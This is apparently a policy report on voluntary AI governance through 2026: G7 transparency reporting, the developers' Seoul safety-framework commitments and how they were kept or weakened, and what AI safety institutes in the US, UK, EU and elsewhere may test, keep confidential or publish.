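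OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) describes using both people and automated tools to attack the company's models. Before launching GPT-4o, OpenAI worked with more than 100 outside testers who spoke 45 languages between them and had access to successive versions of the model for several months. The report also names the American and British AI safety institutes and two independent testing organisations, METR and Apollo, as partners.

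OpenAI did not necessarily test its models more carefully, since Anthropic may have described just as much on its own site. But Anthropic updates that site when it releases models, so someone who follows the link in December 2026 may find practices that were not in place in April 2025. Bogen and colleagues warn about this problem with links in general and recommend that companies put the information directly into their reports, even if they have to copy it from elsewhere.

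OpenAI's longer answer is also incomplete, because it describes who tests the models and how, but not which results would prevent a release. OpenAI gives some of this information in an earlier answer about its safety framework. A model that scores "High" for a dangerous capability needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one that scores "Critical" needs them before the company develops it further.

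The next question is whether the companies use incident reports to help identify risks. Both answered "yes", which makes them easy to compare on this question but gives very little information about either one.

Version 2.0 makes more of the answers comparable in this way. Both companies could tick the box for red-teaming by independent outsiders, and the OECD could count how many companies ticked it. But a company that hired 100 testers for several months would tick the same box as one that hired two for an afternoon. Readers would still need the free text to tell the two companies apart, and the questionnaire does not rule out answers that consist mainly of links.

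Some of the other changes match what Bogen and colleagues recommended in January 2026, including separate guidance for different roles and a mix of tick boxes and open questions. Bogen and colleagues also wanted companies to disclose whether independent auditors had reviewed any part of a report and what the auditors found, but Version 2.0 has no question on that.

### Pledges and reports in 2026

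When it launched version 2.0, the OECD (2026) named 55 organisations that had pledged to complete a report. Only 20 of them had filed by 30 November, and those that had not included Amazon, Capgemini, Mistral AI, SoftBank and Zalando. The pledge carried no deadline, so they may still file. The OECD originally encouraged organisations to file by 1 September for its next analysis, but that analysis will now include reports filed by 15 January 2027, according to the OECD's *Inside AI risk management*.

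Bogen and colleagues found that fewer than half of the 17 organisations on the task force that helped to design the framework had also filed a report in the first round. However, at least 14 organisations, including Anthropic, Hitachi and NTT, filed in 2026 without appearing on the list of pledges, so the list is a poor guide to who will report.

The leading developers had the following records at the end of November 2026. Google's pledge and second report are very likely but not confirmed.

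| Developer | Report in 2025 | Pledge in May 2026 | Report in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Yes | Yes | No |
| Anthropic | Yes | No | Yes |
| Cohere | No | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Probably | Probably |
| Meta | No | No | No |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Mistral AI | No | Yes | No |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| xAI | No | No | No |

Meta and xAI are the most notable companies that have not filed a report under the G7 framework. Companies that don't file may still take part in other arrangements, as xAI does through its agreement with CAISI, the American institute. No Chinese developer has filed either, and China appears to fall outside all three groups of eligible jurisdictions.

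The OECD had published 35 reports for 2026 by the end of November, ten more than in the whole of 2025. Most of the growth came from France, which held the G7 presidency and hosted the launch of version 2.0. French organisations filed ten reports, after none the year before. Japan's total slipped from nine to eight, and Britain and Italy still had none. Promotion by a host government evidently increases reporting, though it is too early to know whether the new French participants will report again after the presidency moves on.

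### AI agents in the 2026 reports

In November 2026, the OECD began publishing findings from the first 31 version 2.0 reports. Its analysts pointed out that the new mix of tick boxes and text shows how many organisations claim a practice and how they carry it out.

The most detailed figures concern agents. According to the OECD's *Governing agentic AI*, published on 1 December, 26 of the 31 organisations build or deploy them. Of these, 20 reported specific practices for identifying agents' risks, and 16 described how they deal with agents when managing risk over a system's life. Only eight described assessing the whole system around the model, including the tools and data an agent can reach and the other systems it connects to.

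Whole-system assessment matters because the harm an agent can cause depends heavily on its permissions. A model that can only draft an email poses less risk than the same model with permission to send it, and a test of the model alone would miss the difference. One of the organisations that assessed more than the model, a micro-enterprise with fewer than ten employees, checked which connectors and tools each AI product could reach and what the product could do without human action.

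Six of the 26 organisations reported no specific way of identifying agents' risks, although the form has a box for it. Some may use their ordinary risk procedures for agents. Others may have very little to assess, because the 26 include organisations with a handful of internal research agents as well as companies that have put agents into thousands of product releases. The 20 that did report such practices may also differ greatly in thoroughness. These figures count claims by organisations that volunteered to report, so they cannot support an estimate for the AI industry.

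### The argument for a low threshold

The OECD has deliberately made the framework easy to join. Small firms often lack compliance staff, and a demanding form could deter them. Yasushi Masaki, the OECD's deputy secretary-general, said the streamlined process would particularly help small and medium-sized enterprises, according to IT-Online. Companies that already comply with EU rules can reuse some of that work, since about 80% of version 2.0's questions relate to EU requirements, according to the OECD's *Bridging frameworks*.

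The case for reporting also rests on what organisations learn from filing. In the Japanese Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Reporting Framework*, participants describe internal benefits from the process. Bogen and colleagues explain that filling in the form can prompt a company to settle who is responsible for what, gather scattered policies and notice gaps. Other companies can then read the report and borrow from it. Even a modest report may therefore be useful, particularly to a firm writing its first AI policy.

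The evidence for these benefits comes largely from organisations that chose to take part. The OECD's *The HAIP Reporting Framework* draws on interviews with 11 of the first 19 participants, whose reasons for filing ranged from visibility among international bodies to standing with policymakers. None of this evidence measures whether a company's AI systems became safer. According to Bogen and colleagues, University of Tokyo researchers met objections when they proposed scoring or ranking the reports. Companies understandably want to avoid being ranked, but customers and governments would find the reports more useful if they could tell strong practices from weak ones.

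Easy entry has also changed who takes part. Although the code is meant for developers of advanced AI, the 2026 participants include RATP, which runs much of the public transport in Paris, and Fayston Preparatory School in South Korea. When the OECD calculates the share of organisations that follow a practice, it gives the school the same weight as OpenAI. The OECD could largely solve this by publishing separate figures for model developers, since organisations now have to state their role on the form.

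Bringing in the missing developers will be harder. A simpler form is unlikely to persuade Meta and xAI, which could easily spare someone for the three or four hours the OECD thinks a report takes. Bogen and colleagues suggest that governments and large customers consider giving credit for meaningful reports when they award contracts or funding. That would give companies a commercial reason to file, but it would also make it more important to check their reports.

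## What did developers promise at the Bletchley summits, and who checks?

Governments and companies have made separate promises at the Bletchley summits. The governments' declarations mostly cover what governments themselves intend to do. The companies' promises are more specific, especially the Seoul commitments of May 2024, in which they promised to publish safety frameworks and, in the extreme case, to stop developing a model. No official body checks whether the companies have kept these promises. Outside organisations have tried to check, and by December 2025 they had found frameworks from 12 of the 20 signatories.

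### What governments declared

At the Bletchley summit in November 2023, which focused mainly on safety, governments agreed that developers of unusually powerful systems have "a particularly strong responsibility" for making them safe, including through testing, according to the UK government's text of the declaration. The governments also set out to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, an effort that produced the International AI Safety Report, and to develop domestic policies that reflect those risks. New Zealand joined the declaration in October 2024.

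In Seoul, six months after Bletchley, governments widened the agenda to cover safety, innovation and inclusivity. Ministers also agreed to work on shared thresholds for severe risks before the next summit, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. Shared thresholds would have given every government the same standard for deciding when a model is too dangerous to release.

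The Paris summit of February 2025 ended with a declaration on safe, ethical, open and inclusive AI. Its 61 signatories included China, India, France, Germany and the African Union, according to The Week's *88 countries organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026). The United States, which has most of the leading developers, and Britain, which started the summits, did not sign.

Both endorsed the AI Impact Summit's New Delhi Declaration a year later, as did China. The declaration contains very little about safety that a government could object to. It does not use the words "safety", "risk" or "frontier", and it uses "voluntary" ten times. In the section on "Secure and Trusted AI", governments recognise the importance of security and of "industry-led voluntary measures", and welcome a shared collection of tools and benchmarks. The other six sections cover access to computing, economic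 growth, science, social inclusion, skills and energy. The declaration omits the shared thresholds that ministers had discussed in Seoul.

India chose this emphasis as host, but it also suited the American government. "We totally reject global governance of AI," the White House official Michael Kratsios said in New Delhi, according to TIME. Safety may return to the agenda at the Geneva summit in June 2027. Switzerland has chosen the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust", and its communications office, BAKOM, lists "trustworthy, responsible and safe use" as one of two priorities, alongside prosperity.

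### The Seoul commitments

Safety frameworks predate the Seoul summit. METR, a nonprofit that studies dangerous capabilities in AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first framework that September. Shortly before Bletchley, the British government asked leading developers to publish their safety policies. The government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* already described the main steps: a company sets risk thresholds in advance, commits to specific safeguards at each one, and prepares to pause if those safeguards are not ready.

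On 21 May 2024, sixteen companies made this practice a joint commitment by promising to publish "a safety framework focused on severe risks" by the next summit, in France. AGORA's copy of the text has eight numbered paragraphs under three outcomes.

Most of the detail comes under the first outcome, on managing risk. Companies promise to:

- assess the risks of a frontier model before deploying it and, "as appropriate", before and during training;
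- set thresholds at which a severe risk would be "deemed intolerable" unless they adequately reduce it, and explain how they chose them;
- say which safeguards will keep risks below the thresholds, such as changes to a model's behaviour or better security for its weights;
- set out what they will do if a model reaches a threshold, and "in the extreme" not develop or deploy it at all;
- keep investing in better ways to do all of this.

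The second outcome is accountability inside the company, which means assigning people and resources to the work. The third is transparency, which includes a promise to publish how the company carries out the commitments, except where publication would increase risk or reveal more commercial secrets than the public benefit justifies. Companies should share the more sensitive details with "trusted actors", including their home governments, again "as appropriate". They also promise to explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing their models.

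Suppose a company has set its threshold at the point where a model could guide a novice through making a known pathogen, and tests before release show the model can do this. The company then has to add safeguards, such as filters that block the relevant answers, and assess the risk that remains. It may release the model only if that risk falls below the threshold, and it must stop developing the model if no safeguard would be enough. The company sets the threshold, runs the tests and decides whether the safeguards work. The commitments call for outside advice on setting thresholds, but they give nobody outside the company a vote on the release.

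The companies' approaches "as detailed in paragraphs I-VIII" may also evolve, as long as the companies publicly explain the changes and the reasons for them. Paragraph IV contains the promise not to develop an intolerably dangerous model, so a company could argue that it may revise even this promise if it explains why in public.

### Who signed, and who published

The British government added more companies to the list on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit. MLex (2025) noted a significant increase in the number of Chinese firms. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts four late additions, bringing the total to 20 signatories. The asterisks below mark these four companies.

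| Record on safety frameworks | Signatories |
|---|---|
| Published before the Seoul summit | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI |
| Published after it, by March 2025 | Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic\*, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia\*, xAI (as a draft) |
| Published something related | IBM (a summary of its existing AI governance), Samsung (a framework for AI on devices) |
| Published nothing by December 2025 | 01.AI\*, Inflection AI, MiniMax\*, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |

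The record comes from METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running list of what companies have published. It omits two important Chinese developers, DeepSeek and Alibaba, because they never signed the summit commitments.

The Paris summit was the only deadline in the Seoul commitments, and nobody set another. Unlike organisations that report under the G7 code, the signatories have no secretariat to report to and no reporting form. The UK government's page on the commitments shows no update since new signatories were added in February 2025. Summit hosts have no duty to ask about promises made at earlier summits, and India evidently did not. In New Delhi, companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta and the Indian developer Sarvam AI made new voluntary commitments, according to *The Big Picture*, published by the consultancy The Asia Group. These emphasised sharing data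 on how people use AI, and TIME found no overt mention in them of earlier summits' attempts to coordinate government action on risk.

METR counted 12 frameworks in March 2025, the month after the Paris summit, and the same 12 in December. Two of the companies without one, Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai), still had not published a framework in June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

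### What the frameworks contain

METR read the 12 frameworks and recorded which of nine common elements each one includes.

| Element | Frameworks with it | Missing from |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards on deployed models | 12 | None |
| Oversight inside or outside the company | 12 | None |
| Plans to update the framework | 12 | None |
| Security for model weights | 11 | Naver |
| Thresholds for dangerous capabilities | 9 | Cohere, Naver, Nvidia |
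| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | Cohere, Magic, Nvidia |
| Timing or frequency of evaluations | 9 | Cohere, Nvidia, xAI |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Amazon, Cohere, Naver, xAI |
| Testing that draws out a model's full abilities | 7 | Cohere, Magic, Naver, Nvidia, xAI |

Six companies have all nine elements: Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The other six each lack a condition for halting deployment, development or both, even though the promise to stop in the extreme case was the most striking part of the Seoul commitments. The missing capability thresholds are easier to defend, because the Seoul text allows companies to base thresholds on estimates of risk, for example.

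The frameworks also cover different dangers. Most address large-scale catastrophes, including those from biological weapons and cyberattacks. Cohere's framework instead covers harms such as malware, child sexual exploitation and illegal discrimination.

Even when companies chose the same danger, they set different thresholds for it. In the frameworks that METR compared, Anthropic's lower threshold for weapons of mass destruction applied to a model that could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use such a weapon. OpenAI's "High" threshold covered models that could help novices create known biological or chemical threats, measured against the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind considered how much expected harm a model would add, at severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI. G42 considered someone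 with only introductory biology experience.

A test showing that a model is below one of these thresholds may therefore reveal little about the others. Yi Zeng, a Chinese AI researcher, said when the companies signed the Seoul commitments that thresholds "need to be interoperable", according to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024). The companies' thresholds are not interoperable, and the commitments do not require them to be.

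### Grading the promises

METR's table records whether an element is present, not how good it is, so a company that intends to look into outside oversight can get the same mark as one that already has it. Other researchers have tried to measure quality. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores the frameworks of 12 developers on 65 criteria and includes the reasoning for all 780 scores, so that a company can dispute a particular judgement.

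The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, relies more on its reviewers' discretion. Its staff collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026 and sent out a survey, which five answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies from A to F in the areas they knew best, deciding for themselves how to weigh the evidence. For safety frameworks, Anthropic received a B-, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C- and xAI a D. Z.ai, which had signed the Seoul commitments but had not published a framework, received a D-, the same grade as Alibaba, which had not signed. Mistral, another signatory, received an F.

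The reviewers found that companies rarely express thresholds in numbers, so outsiders can't easily tell what evidence would trigger stronger safeguards. They also doubted that anyone at some companies has the authority to stop a release. OpenAI's leadership can override its safety advisory group, and xAI's framework has no named decision-maker. The two trackers seem to disagree about xAI. METR credited the company with conditions for halting deployment, but the Future of Life Institute found no procedure linking a breached threshold to a release decision. Both could be right if xAI has written down a condition without saying who must act on it.

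Companies' scores for keeping the earlier White House commitments of 2023 are similarly uneven. Longterm Wiki, a machine-written reference site, lists scores for 16 companies, apparently taken from a 2025 study. These are not the same 16 companies that signed in Seoul.

| Commitment | Average score | Companies that scored zero |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing safety research | 71% | 2 of 16 |
| Red-teaming | 62% | 3 of 16 |
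| Watermarking | 48% | 6 of 16 |
| Letting outsiders report problems | 34.4% | 8 of 16 |
| Securing model weights | 17% | 11 of 16 |

These figures are second-hand and deserve some caution. The lowest score is the hardest to interpret because companies have good reason to keep their protections for model weights secret. The Future of Life Institute declines to grade this practice because companies so rarely disclose it. A score of zero may mean that a company has poor security, or only that it has not disclosed its protections.

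None of the trackers can look inside a company, so they all measure what companies publish. The Future of Life Institute says it has to assume that official reports are truthful.

### Late, missing and weakened promises

At Bletchley, four leading developers agreed to open their models for testing before release. By late April 2024, three of them had not given the British institute this access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024). Computer Weekly asked the responsible ministry whether voluntary promises were enough and when it would push for mandatory ones. The ministry replied that the agreements reached in Seoul "speak for themselves".

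Some companies missed the Paris deadline. xAI had only a draft framework in March 2025, but had replaced it with a full version by December. When Inflection AI signed, a statement attributed to its co-founder Reid Hoffman mentioned looking forward to "discussing our safety framework alongside other companies" in France, but METR's list still showed no framework from the company at the end of 2025. The French company Mistral has not published one either.

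OpenAI has published its framework but has made little visible commitment to one part of the transparency promise, sharing details with governments. When the Future of Life Institute asked about reporting serious incidents to governments, the company said it had no written requirement to notify any outside body. OpenAI therefore decides each time whether to report, unless a law requires it. This doesn't necessarily break the Seoul commitments, which ask companies to share details with their governments only "as appropriate".

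The most serious retreat is from developers' promises to halt development. In February 2026 Anthropic issued version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, according to METR's *Published company policies*. Earlier versions had committed the company to pause unilaterally if it could not make a model safe enough. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that under the new version Anthropic would consider a pause, depending partly on what its competitors were doing. They also found that OpenAI had allowed itself to adjust its requirements in response to competitors, that Google DeepMind had in effect dropped its earlier pause commitments, and that Meta had weakened its own. METR's table predates Anthropic's revision, so its count of eight frameworks with conditions for halting development may now be too high.

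Some of the companies cite competition as the reason. They argue that if one developer stops while the others carry on, a less careful company may build the dangerous model anyway. Anthropic and OpenAI have each since endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development. Both say that well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, would have to stop at the same time and on terms that everyone can verify.

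This argument has some force, but it applied equally in May 2024, when these companies promised to stop in the extreme case without mentioning their rivals. Having many companies sign the same text should have eased the problem, because each could expect the others to stop too. But that expectation was never very secure, because DeepSeek and Alibaba had not signed and nobody checked compliance, so a company had no good way of knowing whether a rival would keep its promise. One of the reviewers said that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

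The retreat may break the Seoul commitments, but no body exists to settle the question. The promise in paragraph IV has no exception for competition, which suggests a breach. However, the companies also said that their approaches could evolve, and Anthropic made its change in a public document.

### Did the promises change what companies do?

In the Seoul commitments, the three leading developers largely promised what they were already doing. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) points out that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all had safety frameworks by then. When OpenAI signed, its Anna Makanju said the commitments would promote wider use of practices "like the Preparedness Framework OpenAI adopted last year".

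The evidence that the Seoul summit had an effect is stronger for the other 13 original signatories. Seven of them published a framework in the ten months after the summit, and none of the remaining six did in the following nine months. If companies had been publishing for their own reasons, a few more frameworks would probably have appeared later in 2025, so the deadline seems to have prompted companies to publish until it passed. The timing does not prove that the summit prompted all seven, since some might have published anyway to reassure customers or prepare for regulation.

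A company can also publish a framework without changing how it builds or releases models. Companies have sometimes held models back. In 2026 Anthropic restricted access to its Mythos system, which could find and exploit unknown software vulnerabilities without human guidance, and later publicly released a successor with more safeguards. The Seoul commitments call for this kind of restraint, but Anthropic had its own policy before the Seoul summit, and fear of liability or reputational damage could have led it to the same decision. None of the trackers identifies a model that a company withheld because of its Seoul commitments.

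The commitments may have had their largest effect through legislation. When the companies signed, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio said that the voluntary promise would "obviously" need regulation alongside it. California's SB 53 now requires large frontier developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework that includes their thresholds for catastrophic risk. The duty to comply is the main advance on the Seoul text, because a company that ignores its own framework may now break the law. But developers still write the frameworks themselves and can presumably word them cautiously.

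Companies' work on safety frameworks slowed after the Paris summit, but the law also appears to have revived it. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the United States and the EU. Mistral may have to do the same because it has signed the EU code of practice, which providers can use to show that they comply with the AI Act. The code requires signatories whose models pose systemic risk to define measurable tiers of that risk.

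## What do AI safety institutes learn from developers, and what may they pass on?

An AI safety institute can learn things about a model that its developer never publishes. It may test the model months before release, sometimes with the safeguards removed, and tell the developer what it found. Most of this information stays between the institute and the developer. The disclosure regime is the set of agreements or rules that determine what a developer shows an institute and what the institute may publish or pass on. It varies between countries, and where it relies on voluntary agreements, its detailed terms are mostly secret.

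### From the agreement to the report

Outside the EU, a test usually starts with an agreement between the institute and the developer. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the agreements that CAISI, the American centre, signed in May 2026 cover joint research and assessment both before and after release. The government also renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect new instructions from the commerce secretary.

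NIST announced these agreements without publishing their texts, so outsiders can't tell whether a company may veto a publication, how long the centre may keep what it receives, or whether the centre may share results with another government. The British institute's access agreements are not public either. The British government has published memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI, but these are general statements about cooperation that do not set the terms of a test.

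Once an agreement is in place, the developer gives the institute access to the model. According to NIST, developers often supply versions with reduced or no safeguards. The public version of a chatbot refuses many dangerous requests, so testing it may show only that the refusals work. With the safeguards reduced or removed, the institute can measure what the model can do, which matters if someone later bypasses the safeguards or steals the model. The institute can test the safeguards separately on the normal version.

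The result of a test depends on how the institute sets it up. To test whether a model can find flaws in software, for example, an institute has to choose suitable tasks, give the model tools, and decide how long it may work and how many attempts it gets. A model that fails with poor tools may succeed with better ones. Drawing out a model's full ability is called capability elicitation, and an institute that does it badly may conclude that a dangerous model is harmless.

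After testing, the institute gives the developer its findings, so the developer can fix a weakness or add safeguards before release. In the United States, experts from other agencies may take part in the tests and regularly give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings. The published outline gives the US centre no power to stop a release.

The public sees little of this work. By May 2026 the American centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of advanced models that were still unreleased, but had published reports on only a few. The Canadian institute has tried to say what evaluators should publish and what they should withhold. AISI summarises its position as maximum transparency combined with "selective disclosure". Evaluators should state what a test was for and how they ran it, but withhold sensitive material such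 as test questions on biological weapons or details of successful attacks on safeguards. Publishing this material could help criminals and make the test unreliable, because developers train models on text from the internet, and a model that has seen the questions may score well without having the ability being tested.

### Consent in most countries, compulsion in the EU

The EU AI Office can compel developers to cooperate because it is part of the European Commission, which can demand documents from any provider of a general-purpose model under Article 91 of the AI Act. Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate a model, or appoint independent experts to do so, if the documents are not enough to judge whether the provider complies or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk. It can request access to the model, including its source code, through the provider's programming interface or other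 technical means. A provider that refuses risks a fine. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2026.

The act also covers secrecy in more detail than the voluntary agreements do. Under Article 78, officials must protect trade secrets and may request only the data they strictly need. They may exchange confidential information with "regulatory authorities" outside the EU if the two sides have an arrangement that protects it adequately. A narrow reading of that term may exclude the British and American institutes, because neither is a regulator.

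| Institute | Legal basis | Access to models | Confidentiality | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Government body, not a regulator | Voluntary agreements | Terms of access not public | Research, methods and some test results |
| US centre (CAISI, now CAISSI) | Part of NIST, not a regulator | Voluntary agreements | Terms not public; some testing is classified | Guidance; reports on models stopped in 2026 |
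| EU AI Office | EU AI Act | Can demand documents and access | Set by Article 78 | List of models with systemic risk; no general duty to publish test results |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | Government body, not a regulator | Voluntary cooperation | Favours "selective disclosure" | Research and guidance |
| South Korean AI Safety Institute | Provided for in the AI Basic Act | Cooperation; developers of the largest models report to the science ministry | General law on official information | Research and guidance |

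South Korea's system falls between the voluntary ones and the EU's. Its AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, provides for the country's AI safety institute and requires developers of the largest models to assess and reduce risks. But developers submit the results to the science minister, so this requirement alone does not give the institute access to a model.

Freedom of information laws rarely make public what the institutes don't disclose. In Britain, Canada, South Korea and the United States, these laws have exceptions that can protect a company's trade secrets, so a journalist who asks for a developer's test documents may well get nothing. In 2026, a nonprofit asked about the American government's new system for reviewing models, and the government used such an exception.

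### The American framework for early access

President Trump ordered that system on 2 June 2026. The order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), tells officials to design a voluntary framework with developers. It deals with cyber capabilities, such as finding and exploiting weaknesses in software, and would work roughly as follows:

- A developer asks the government whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, using a classified set of tests.
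- If it does count, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
- The developer and the government together choose the trusted partners, which get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of important systems.

The 30 days therefore come before release to the selected partners, not the public. The order sets no interval between the two releases. If the government received a model on 1 January and used the full period, partners could have it on 31 January, and the public might wait another week or several months.

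The order gives the American AI centre only a small part in this work. The Treasury, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA lead it, and they must consult the centre's parent body, NIST, among others. The order lets officials share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a company may not learn exactly why its model crossed the threshold.

### Two models withdrawn

The Commerce Department can also control a release through export controls. Ten days after the order, it applied them to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the company took both off the market. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal policy institute, described the action as a ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5, the publicly available version of Mythos 5. Anthropic presumably withdrew the models from everyone because it could not reliably check each user's nationality. The models returned on 1 July, according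 to *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026).

OpenAI then limited the release of GPT-5.6, offering it on 26 June only to a small group of partners and saying the government had requested this. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, says the news site Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had cleared a broad launch. The think tank argues that OpenAI had taken note of what happened to Anthropic, and that a framework backed by this sort of threat is voluntary "in name only".

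The order expressly rules out a mandatory licence, and Just Security, a law and policy site, argued that the administration could not lawfully have created one without a statute. Both points can be true even though the government restricted Anthropic's models, because it did so under export control powers, which are separate from the June order. OpenAI's own statement shows that it delayed a launch at officials' request. The evidence that it did so out of fear is circumstantial, and even the Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate.

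The episode also showed that a ban on foreign users could cut off institutes abroad in the middle of a test unless the US government exempted them. These institutes depend heavily on access to American models.

### A framework the public cannot read

Officials finished the framework around the start of August and presented it to developers at the White House on 4 August. The companies present, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, agreed to the arrangement, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). The government did not publish the text, the thresholds or the names of the trusted partners. Companies outside the meeting could not easily tell whether a future model would be covered.

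Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, had used the Freedom of Information Act to request the framework and information on its participants and legal authority. It sued on 1 September. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) set out the nonprofit's complaint that the executive branch was choosing which companies could release products, and which customers could have them, without oversight from Congress or the public.

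On 30 October the government refused to release anything, despite having reached an agreement with Protect Democracy in September, as The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported. It withheld all 30 records it had found, 60 pages in total. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) lists what they were:

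| Record | Length | Main reasons for withholding it |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July | 7 pages | National security, a law on sharing cybersecurity information, internal deliberations |
| Draft of the executive order, dated 24 May | 7 pages | Internal deliberations and legal advice |
| 28 messages, nearly all emails, telling AI developers which partners could have early access | 46 pages | National security, the same cybersecurity law, confidential business information |

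The government said disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". It also gave a commercial reason for secrecy, which was that the lists of trusted partners came from companies' confidential customer lists.

The messages run from 25 June to 17 September. Their dates alone show that officials were already approving partners five weeks before they finished the framework. The earliest is dated the day before OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6, although the index does not list which company received it.

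More than two dozen organisations from the left and right signed Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), according to Semafor. The letter called for the White House to release the framework and warned that a lack of accountability would probably damage public trust. In the U.S. Senate's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), senators asked for a framework in law that companies and their customers could read and, in the meantime, an unclassified explanation of current policy. They would accept a classified annex, so that the government could publish the procedure and keep the sensitive tests secret.

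### Silence from the American centre

The centre used to publish some of its findings about models. In September 2025 and May 2026 it reported on models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. DeepSeek lets anyone download these models, so the centre could test them without an agreement and had no duty of confidence to the company.

In June 2026, officials told the centre to pause its public reports on models while they carried out the president's order, according to a Wall Street Journal story relayed in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, objected that open findings help later researchers and that the DeepSeek reports had helped American businesses avoid unsafe products. In *CAISI Letter* (Budd, 2026), he supported the NSA's involvement but asked the White House to let the centre keep publishing "to the extent possible".

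The pause was still in place in November, according to an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). It applies only to findings about models, so other institutes can still learn how the centre runs its tests. For example, NIST has asked for public comments until February 2027 on the centre's draft guidance for measuring how much AI improves what people can do.

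By then the government had given the centre its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), using the president's preferred term for AI. It had no permanent director and a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear that this could lead officials to soften or withhold unwelcome findings. Others think closer ties to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. When findings go unpublished, it is hard for outsiders to tell which is happening, including foreign institutes that receive only a summary.

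### What the network's members have agreed to share

The founding text of the institutes' network does not require members to exchange anything. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission Statement* (2024), issued in San Francisco on 21 November, sets four priorities: research, testing, guidance and the inclusion of more countries. Under testing, members' work "may include" joint exercises and sharing results from national evaluations "as appropriate". The statement attaches that phrase, or "where appropriate", to all four priorities.

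The statement leaves each member free to decide what to share. It could hardly require more, because an institute cannot promise to hand over information that a secrecy law or its agreement with a developer requires it to protect. The statement also contains no common rules for handling confidential material, so members need a separate arrangement before they can exchange it safely.

The network described its December 2025 name change as a refocusing, and UK government officials said members would concentrate on the science of testing. Testing methods are much easier to share than findings, because a guide to good testing need not reveal anything about a particular company's model.

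The guidance that members completed around their Seoul meeting in July 2026 is of this kind. It advises outside evaluators on choosing benchmarks for a clear purpose, drawing out a model's abilities, keeping logs and finding errors. It also covers the settings and scoring rules that evaluators have to match to get comparable results. If two institutes use different settings, a gap between their scores may be due more to the settings than to differences between the models.

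Individual members have written about related problems. Singapore's institute discussed how to test a whole AI system, including the tools and data around the model, in realistic conditions. The French institute suggested that evaluators with little time start by asking what decision their results will inform, then run tests that need few resources to see whether a more intensive one is worthwhile.

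### Joint tests

Members have gone beyond guidance and tested models together. The best-known early cases were bilateral. In November 2024 the American and British institutes reported on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. *US AI Safety Institute*, an online reference page from EA Crux Project, describes this as the first joint evaluation by the two governments. In December the two institutes reported on OpenAI's o1. Each institute ran its own tests, and they published the results together.

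The network also held at least three exercises of its own, all intended mainly to improve methods.

| Exercise | Participants | Models | Tasks | Main lesson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bilateral, November 2024 | US, UK | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | Biology, cyber, software and AI development, safeguards | Known methods could get round many of the safeguards tested |
| Bilateral, December 2024 | US, UK | OpenAI o1 | Biology, cyber, software and AI development | Broadly similar to comparable models, but stronger on some cyber tasks |
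| Network pilot, November 2024 | Led by US, UK and Singapore | Meta's Llama 3.1 405B | General knowledge, accuracy when working from a supplied text, several languages | Small differences in set-up can change results |
| Second network exercise, early 2025 | Nine members, without the US | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | Harmful requests in ten languages | Safeguards and automated grading vary by language |
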